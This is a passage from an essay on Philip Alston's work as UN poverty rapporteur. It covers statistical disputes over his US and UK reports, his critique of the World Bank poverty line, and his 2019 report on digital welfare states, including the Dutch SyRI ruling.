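Alston used the first and third of these figures, and also took his total of 40 million people in poverty from the official measure. That measure dates from the 1960s and leaves out food stamps, housing aid and tax credits. Robert Rector and Jamie Bryan Hall of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this omission their main objection in *Don’t Believe the UN’s Propaganda About ‘Extreme Poverty’ in the US* (Rector and Hall, 2018). They had a point, and Alston was inconsistent. He cited the supplemental measure, on which poverty fell from 26 per cent in 1967 to 16 per cent in 2012, to show that welfare works, but he counted the poor using the official measure, which ignores most of that help. This choice added almost 3 million people to the number in extreme poverty,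 but it did not inflate his total, because the supplemental rate in 2016 was higher than the official one, at 14 per cent against 12.7.

The government's figure has bigger problems. At $4 a day, a person has about $1,500 a year for rent, food, health care and everything else. Poverty researchers told Stein that Heritage's approach also overlooks families who go into debt to keep spending. Deaton, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubted that many of the poorest people answer the spending survey, which 40 per cent of those approached do not complete. In The Strategist's *How American poverty became ‘fake news’* (2018), he objected to the government calling its own Census Bureau's number "exaggerated". He also wrote that Alston had used only Census figures, although the 5.3 million came from Deaton's own article. White House economists had questioned parts of the rebuttal before its release.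 Next to a sentence about fair access to housing assistance, one wrote "Massive waiting lists for vouchers", according to Quartz's *Deleted comments about American poverty from Trump’s economics advisors*.

Part of the dispute was about terminology. Alston described 18.5 million Americans as living in "extreme poverty" and gave a separate figure of 5.3 million for "absolute poverty". The World Bank uses "extreme poverty" for people below its international poverty line, so readers could easily have misunderstood his larger figure. Another figure in his report has held up less well. Citing the researchers Luke Shaefer and Kathryn Edin, he wrote that the number of children of single mothers living on $2 a day rose by 748 per cent after the 1996 welfare reform. Meyer, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty*, checked survey answers from 2011 against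 tax and benefit records. More than 90 per cent of the 3.6 million households that reported less than $2 a day per person in cash were not in extreme poverty once the researchers counted benefits in kind, unreported income and substantial assets. They concluded that welfare reform could not have raised extreme poverty substantially.

In July 2018 the White House went further and announced that the war on poverty was largely over. It preferred to measure poverty by what families consume, which put about 3 per cent of Americans, or roughly 10 million people, in poverty, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). The Nation reported that the economists whose research supported this method conceded that the 3 per cent level was arbitrary, because they had designed the measure to show the trend. The measure is useful evidence of that trend, and Kearney and Sullivan (2025) list the belief that US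 poverty has not declined as a common misconception. Alston did not hold that belief, though his headline figures could give that impression.

### The United Kingdom, November 2018

Alston visited the United Kingdom from 5 to 16 November 2018. He held consultations in London, Oxford, Bristol, Newcastle, Cardiff, Edinburgh, Glasgow and Belfast, and in Clacton-on-Sea and neighbouring Jaywick on the Essex coast. He also received more than 300 written submissions. According to Pulse Nigeria, it was only the second visit by a poverty rapporteur to a western European country this century, after one to Ireland in 2011.

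In *Visit to the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, Alston (2019) reported that 14 million people, a fifth of the population, lived in poverty. The figure came from the Social Metrics Commission, an independent group with cross-party support. His estimate that 1.5 million people had been destitute in 2017, unable to afford basic essentials, came from research for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity. He also cited the Institute for Fiscal Studies' forecast that child poverty would approach 40 per cent by 2021. Rough sleeping in England had risen by 165 per cent since 2010.

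Alston blamed the spending cuts that began in 2010. The government had frozen working-age benefits since 2016 while prices rose, capped the total benefits a household could receive, and limited support to two children per family. It had cut its funding to English local authorities by 49 per cent in real terms over seven years, and the number of civil legal aid cases had fallen by 82 per cent. Alston agreed with the principle of Universal Credit, which merges six benefits into one, but new claimants waited at least five weeks for their first payment. Those who took an advance had to repay it out of later payments. He also credited the government for changes in the 2018 budget that would lift an estimated 200,000 people out of poverty.

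Britain has ratified the economic covenant, so here Alston could apply the test for deliberate cuts in General Comment No. 3. He held that a country with Britain's resources could not justify the cuts, which clearly violated its obligations. Ministers said they had needed to save money. Alston replied that much of the cost had moved to hospitals, the police and local councils, and that Britain was spending £78 billion a year dealing with poverty, not counting benefits. He inferred that the motive was ideological, but the £78 billion is poor evidence of what ministers intended, though it is a reason to doubt the savings.

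Prime Minister Theresa May disagreed with Alston's preliminary findings, and Amber Rudd, the work and pensions secretary, said she was disappointed by the language. Chancellor Philip Hammond later rejected the findings too, Sadler-Venis reported in *Poverty*. When Alston presented his report in Geneva, the British ambassador spoke for one minute and referred delegates to a written reply. In it, the government defended Universal Credit but accepted his recommendation of a new poverty measure, according to the Big Issue magazine. Rudd had meanwhile softened some rules and admitted that the introduction of Universal Credit was linked to greater food bank use. She was also under pressure from a High Court defeat over the benefit.

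The main statistical dispute was over "absolute" poverty. May told Parliament that a million fewer people were in absolute poverty than in 2010, a record low. This measure fixes the poverty line at 60 per cent of the median income in 2010/11, so the number of poor people falls as long as low incomes rise faster than prices. Alston accepted the figure but called the measure selective and mostly unhelpful. He preferred the Social Metrics Commission's line, which is 55 per cent of the current median after allowing for savings and unavoidable costs such as housing, childcare and disability. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation had recommended the same measure to him in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Goulden). The Conservatives had themselves committed to a relative measure under David Cameron in 2006, as LSE recalled.

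*Is the special rapporteur right about poverty?*, published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, contains the more damaging criticism that poverty did not clearly rise after 2010 on the Commission's measure. Alston therefore could not use that measure to show that austerity had made more people poor. The Commission had also found that poverty rates among working families had stayed roughly constant since 2001. More of the poor were in work mainly because more people were in work. Alston could still argue that those who were already poor had become poorer, and his evidence on homelessness and food banks supports that.

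His child poverty warning was the weakest part. Alston described a forecast of nearly 40 per cent as "almost one in every two children". The Institute of Economic Affairs pointed out that the rate had been steady at 30 per cent for three years, and official figures show it was still about 30 per cent in 2021/22. A temporary increase in Universal Credit during the pandemic held the rate down for part of that time. The two-child limit, which he had asked the government to repeal, remained in force for years after his mandate ended. A Labour government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish the limit.

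### Publicity, politics and money

Alston planned these visits with the press in mind. In "Much Ado About Poverty" (2019), he and his advisers Bassam Khawaja and Rebecca Riddell said they worked with local groups and journalists and used social media throughout the British investigation. Policy Press' *Journal of Poverty and Social Justice article reveals impact* (2019) lists the results they claimed. More than 3,000 media items appeared, at least 15 MPs from four parties questioned ministers within a week, and both houses of Parliament held debates. The share of the public who named poverty and inequality as a big issue rose by four points in a month, to 21 per cent. The parliamentary activity is good evidence that politicians noticed, but the poll is weaker evidence of an effect on the public, since one month's change could have had other causes.

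In a talk at NYU in October 2019, Alston said that human rights advocates had long assumed governments would comply if they spoke the truth loudly enough, but that this had "very little to do with traction". Many people in Britain associated human rights with terrorists and criminals, so he appealed to British values and said less about treaties, according to the student newspaper Washington Square News. He also wrote lines that reporters would quote, calling Universal Credit "Universal Discredit" and suggesting that the welfare department might seem to be designing a digital version of the Victorian workhouse.

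Such phrases made it easier for governments to call him political. Haley described his statements as politically motivated, and British officials were still complaining about "language and tone" when he presented his final report. Koldo Casla of the campaign group Just Fair told the Big Issue that these complaints were a deliberate tactic to distract from the findings. He was probably right about the officials, who spent more time on Alston's adjectives than on his evidence about the five-week wait. But the workhouse comparison and the talk of ideology were accusations about motive, which Alston's evidence did not establish, and ministers could answer them more easily than the rest of the report.

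Another criticism concerned the private funding of Alston's UN work. The Ford Foundation and the financier George Soros's Open Society Foundations gave NYU several grants to support it. In 2021 Grégor Puppinck, head of the European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative Christian legal group, argued that such funding threatens the independence of UN experts. The usual reply is that the UN leaves them little choice. Devex's *Human rights and poverty expert Philip Alston walks a fine line* noted that the UN gives rapporteurs technical support but no salary, and that Alston kept his full-time job at NYU. He said at the NYU talk that an unpaid post tends to attract people who are "wealthy and underemployed". The grants also went to the university, not to him, and his American and British reports rest largely on official statistics and published research that anyone can check. This answers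 the suspicion that donors bought particular findings, but not the concern that foundations can influence which subjects get a research team. More UN funding would be the obvious remedy.

### The World Bank's poverty line

Alston's last report, published in July 2020, was about how the world measures poverty. The World Bank's international poverty line was then $1.90 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. The Bank had derived it from the national poverty lines of 15 of the poorest countries. By that measure, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 1.9 billion in 1990 to 736 million in 2015, and politicians often cited the fall as proof that the world was close to ending poverty.

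Alston objected that the line was too low for a life of dignity, and that a person could be well above it and still lack decent food or housing. Much of the decline had also taken place in China, and this hid slower progress elsewhere. Almost half the world was still poor by another of the Bank's lines, $5.50 a day. He thought governments were failing to meet the UN's development goals on poverty and inequality. He again called poverty a political choice and asked for fairer taxes and more redistribution.

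The Bank can fairly say that it meant the lowest line for comparing very poor countries and never claimed that people could live decently on $1.90 a day. Alston himself had used Deaton's adaptation of that line for his figure of 5.3 million Americans in "absolute poverty". His criticism was stronger against people who treated the lowest line as the only one. In June 2025 the Bank raised the line to $3 a day, but it still bases the figure on what poor countries consider the minimum, so his objection also applies to the new line.

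## How he came to write on digital technology and welfare

Alston's visits to the United States and Britain also led him to return to the subject of automated decisions, which he had last written about in his 2010 report on robotic weapons. This time he wrote about software that public agencies were already using in decisions about housing, bail and benefits.

### Automated tools in the American and British reports

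In Los Angeles and San Francisco, Alston looked at "coordinated entry" systems, which try to match homeless people to available housing. Applicants answer an intrusive survey, and the system gives each applicant a vulnerability score. At a meeting in San Francisco, someone told him that homeless people felt they were giving up their right to privacy in return for their right to housing. Many feared that the police could see their answers, and after talking to officials and experts, Alston thought they might well be right. Los Angeles had spent about $11 million on technology and extra staff for its system, not counting housing.

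Alston accepted that such systems might be more reliable and objective than older methods, although critics called the scores random. His main objection was that the cities lacked housing, and ranking applicants better does not create any. That is true, but a city with too few homes still has to decide who gets one first.

He was more favourable to the risk assessment tools that a growing number of courts were using to decide whom to release before trial. He welcomed them as a replacement for cash bail because they link detention to risk rather than wealth. But how much risk a society should accept is a political question, and designers can settle it out of public view when they choose which scores count as "high risk". Researchers had also raised concerns that the tools might repeat the biases of earlier judges and that the companies selling them might refuse to disclose how they work, though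 Alston had not found these faults in a particular tool. He thought people who were not poor should care too, since governments often test practices on the poor before applying them more widely.

Cardiff University's *Digital welfare in the UK* describes a meeting in Britain where Alston discussed digital welfare with front-line workers and researchers. Universal Credit was the country's first major government service to be "digital by default". Claimants apply on a website and deal with officials mainly through an online account. The welfare department had assumed that nearly all claimants could manage this, but its 2018 survey found that only 54 per cent could apply online without help. Callers to the department's telephone helpline waited a long time, and its staff had little training. Libraries and charities had to help people who could not manage alone, while councils were cutting library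 budgets.

In his 2019 UN report on Britain, Alston added that a third of new claims failed before the payment stage. He did not show how many failed because of the website, and some applicants were presumably ineligible or changed their minds. The survey is therefore better evidence of a digital barrier.

Automation caused other errors. The Real Time Information system calculates each month's benefit from the earnings that employers report to the tax authority. The department told Alston that 2 per cent of the monthly transactions were incorrect, and that 50 civil servants worked full-time on them. Some claimants waited weeks for the right amount even when they had written proof of the mistake. The system also used fixed monthly periods, so payments could rise and fall sharply just because a claimant's paydays did not line up with them.

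The department was subsidizing software, mostly from private companies, that rated claimants as low, medium or high risk for fraud and error. Officials then checked high-risk claimants more closely without telling them. Alston argued that people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision if they do not know that an automated system helped make it. When he asked ministers about the problems with Universal Credit, they blamed political opponents, the media and the previous benefits system.

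He had announced his conclusion at the end of the visit, in November 2018. Williams (2021), in *It’s the poorest in society who are being surveilled*, quotes his warning that "a digital welfare state is emerging" in place of the post-war welfare state.

### The October 2019 report

Alston developed the subject with Christiaan van Veen, who had advised him since the start of the poverty mandate. In 2019 van Veen set up a project on digital welfare states and human rights at Alston's NYU center. He wrote in OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* that he wanted to bring together digital rights specialists and groups working on poverty and welfare. On 27 June 2019, he and Alston published a Guardian article headlined "How Britain's welfare state has been taken over by shadowy tech consultants".

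Alston and his colleagues were already preparing a report for the UN General Assembly. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights, hosted a consultation in Berlin in February 2019, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sponsored another in April. A public call for evidence drew about 60 submissions from 34 countries, and 22 governments contributed.

Alston defined digital welfare states as states whose social protection systems increasingly depend on digital data and technologies, which governments use to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". He distinguished six uses of the technology. Other scholars have adopted the term, and *The Datafied Welfare State* quotes his definition.

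| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking identity | Kenya told everyone over the age of six to register fingerprints, iris patterns and even DNA in order to use government services. The High Court ruled that registration had to be voluntary for the time being. |
| Assessing eligibility | Ontario automated these decisions with IBM software. By 2015 its auditor had reported 1,132 errors in eligibility and payments, involving about C$140 million. |
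| Calculating and paying benefits | Britain's Real Time Information system works out monthly payments from employers' reports. |
| Detecting fraud | The Dutch SyRI system linked government records to find people who might be cheating. |
| Scoring risk and need | Austria uses an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determine how much help they get. A court in Poland had ruled a similar scheme unconstitutional. |
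| Communicating with claimants | Sweden withdrew a system for dealing with jobseekers in 2018 because as many as 15 per cent of its decisions were probably wrong. |

Australia's "robo-debt" scheme used software that compared benefit records with annual tax data and spread a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who had claimed benefits for six months and then found a job could therefore appear to have earned wages while claiming. The government sent vast numbers of debt notices, with very high error rates. In November 2019, a month after Alston presented his report, it conceded in court that it could not lawfully establish a debt by averaging alone.

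Alston thought automated systems not only made errors but applied rules too rigidly, for example by penalizing a claimant who missed an appointment because a relative urgently needed care. In Australia, jobseekers had to report their activities through a digital dashboard, and the system could suspend their payments without a human decision. He also feared that governments would treat confusion as fraud. If officials compare enough records and keep them indefinitely, they are likely to find an inconsistency in almost anyone's file.

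### Digital identity and Aadhaar

The World Bank had a strong case for digital identity. About 502 million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 357 million in South Asia had no official identification, and people without it may be unable to claim benefits or appeal a refusal. According to the principles the Bank promoted, digital systems could cut costs, bring more people into the financial system, and help women and the poor reach services, but they also carried risks to privacy and security. Alston called the list of benefits an "impressive and by now familiar sales pitch", and thought the Bank relied too heavily on technical fixes and non-binding standards to deal with the risks.

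The largest such system is India's Aadhaar, which began in 2009 and covered more than 1.2 billion people by 2019. Each resident receives a 12-digit number linked to a photograph, fingerprints and an iris scan, and needs the number to collect benefits and subsidies. The Bank praised Aadhaar for helping governments to include disadvantaged groups. Indian critics replied that it collected too much information, made surveillance easier and kept some people from their benefits. The two sides also disagreed about whether Aadhaar had saved money.

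In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar. The majority considered it legitimate for a welfare state to make sure that benefits reach the right people, and saw the collection of biometric data as a minimal intrusion on privacy. The court barred the government from making people link their Aadhaar numbers to their bank accounts or mobile phones, but allowed it to require Aadhaar for benefits.

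Alston reported the ruling without trying to refute it, though he plainly thought the court had been too lenient. His best argument against compulsory use is that it excludes people. People who have done manual labour all their lives often have fingerprints that a scanner cannot read, so the check is most likely to fail for some of the workers who most need the benefit. Letting officials accept another form of proof would solve much of this problem, and Alston wanted every digital welfare system to have a genuine non-digital alternative.

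He also objected that India had introduced Aadhaar before giving it a legal framework. In *Statement by Philip Alston*, his speech to the General Assembly's Third Committee on 18 October 2019, Alston (2019) compared governments that did this to the Queen in *Alice in Wonderland*, with the motto "digital system first, law later". He said the world had spent $18 billion on identity systems the previous year and that the figure would triple within five years.

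### Budget cuts and technology companies

Alston argued that technology makes welfare cuts look like neutral modernization. Governments often digitized their welfare systems while reducing budgets, narrowing eligibility and toughening penalties. They justified the changes on grounds of efficiency, and because software appears scientific, the values built into it were harder to see. He had learned of ministers who made crucial decisions to go digital without consulting anyone, and of officials who made them without real policy discussion because they saw the change as administrative.

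The argument fits those cases better than it fits Britain. Parliament approved the government's benefit freeze and two-child limit, and neither needed new technology. Alston was more convincing when he described how digital systems reverse the burden of accountability, so that claimants must keep proving to the state that they deserve help.

He also argued that technology companies operate in an almost "human rights-free zone" while designing and sometimes running these systems. He identified four arguments that the companies and their supporters used against regulation:

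- Innovation needs freedom from rules. Alston replied that this lets a few executives decide how societies develop.
- The world has no shared values on which to base rules. He pointed out that governments have accepted binding human rights treaties, which courts and expert bodies have applied for decades.
- Governments are too slow. People could make the same complaint about aviation or medicines, but governments regulate both.
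- The market is the best regulator. He thought the industry's recent scandals had disproved this.

Companies had instead written codes of ethics, which usually mentioned human rights but left out the substance of human rights law and any means of enforcement.

The "human rights-free zone" was an exaggeration, at least in Europe, where data protection law already applied to these companies. But human rights treaties mainly bind states, and confidentiality clauses often hide what a contractor does. In South Africa, where about a third of the population received social grants, the government had hired the company Cash Paymaster Services to deliver them. After controversy over the company's fees, deductions from people's grants and its handling of their data, the government moved the work to the Post Office in 2018. The O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University linked this part of the report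 to Alston's earlier work on the privatization of public services.

Alston wanted governments to pass laws requiring technology companies to respect human rights. He thought they should also give each welfare system a proper legal basis, let claimants help design and evaluate it, and provide training, equipment and internet access. In Britain, 11.9 million people lacked the digital skills needed for everyday life. Above all, he wanted governments to first ask how technology could raise poor people's standard of living, rather than how it could save money or catch fraud.

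This last recommendation was the least developed. Alston complained that almost nobody had considered how technology might improve welfare, but he offered few designs of his own. An obvious one would use data matching to find people who are not claiming benefits they are entitled to.

Alston expected critics to call the report one-sided and replied that digital welfare already had "a great many cheerleaders". Seven human rights groups endorsed the report in AlgorithmWatch's *UN* (2019). Most of them had sent him evidence, so their support is not an independent check on his findings. AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, asked for a public register of complex automated systems that affect citizens, and Privacy International wanted the World Bank and other funders held accountable as well as the companies.

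Ronny Patz, a UN specialist at the University of Munich, was more sceptical. According to Kayser-Bril, in *UN special rapporteur on digital technology and social protection*, Patz said that rapporteurs write more for the public than for diplomats, and that it was unclear whether this influences governments. By the time the report came out, Alston had also written for the judges of a Dutch court.

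### SyRI in court

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a tool for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It grew out of earlier data matching by Dutch agencies. In a 2005 project, officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' water use with their recorded living situation, presumably because unusual use could suggest that someone had misreported who lived at an address.

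Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014 without a single vote against, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had objected. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the process. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, formed an alliance and asked the social affairs minister to run an analysis. They could supply up to 17 categories of data, including records of work, taxes, fines, property and housing. A private foundation replaced people's names with codes, linked the records and ran them through a risk model. The minister then sent the agencies a "risk report" on each person who seemed worth investigating. A risk report was not a finding of fraud, but agencies could use it for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

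A coalition of civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union, the FNV, later joined them. Alston heard about the case at the Berlin meeting in February 2019, according to *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020), an account by two people who worked on the case. That autumn he sent the court an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case), which he had prepared with van Veen's project.

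In the brief, Alston argued that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society", as quoted by ASIL. He focused on where the government had used the system. Of 21 completed projects that used SyRI or its precursors between 2008 and 2014, 19 targeted particular neighbourhoods, so everyone in a poor district could come under suspicion because of their address. Alston contrasted this with similar systems for finding tax fraud among middle- and higher-income people, which the Dutch had fiercely opposed and the government had quickly dropped.

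The court ruled against the state on 5 February 2020. It applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but lets a government interfere with it for certain purposes if doing so is necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need. They asked whether the law struck a fair balance between that aim and privacy, and held that a government adopting new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right.

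The Hague District Court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because of its secrecy. The state had not disclosed the risk model, the indicators or the exact data, even to the court. The judges therefore could not check how SyRI worked, and people could not defend themselves against a risk report or find out whether the agencies had used their data correctly.

The judges cited Alston's brief when they explained why the secrecy was so serious. SyRI had been used only in "problem neighbourhoods", and they agreed that such targeting could lead to discrimination and stigma. They did not find that it had done so, and they decided the case on privacy, not on the right to social security that Alston had also raised. His brief strengthened the court's reasoning, but the claimants would probably have won without it.

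Alston may have made more difference outside the courtroom. Hendrickx and Wisman credited his involvement with increasing public debate. But the union's local campaign had already been effective, and Rotterdam's mayor had stopped using SyRI in July 2019, before Alston wrote to the court.

Alston called the judgment "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow" in a UN statement carried by Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The Dutch government did not appeal, and some agencies reviewed or stopped similar systems. But the court had rejected only this law, not risk scoring in general, and the responsible minister said in April 2020 that she would keep exploring risk models for social security.

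### After the mandate

The NYU project continued after Alston's term ended that month. In 2021 it published research with two Ugandan organizations on how Uganda's national digital ID had excluded many women and older people from health care and benefits. In 2022 it criticized the World Bank for helping to spread such systems. In Britain, Williams reported in July 2021 that welfare algorithms were profiling millions of people without their knowledge.

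Lawmakers have since moved towards some of the safeguards Alston wanted. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as "high-risk", with duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organizations more freedom to make important decisions entirely by computer, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about such a decision and let them contest it and request human review.
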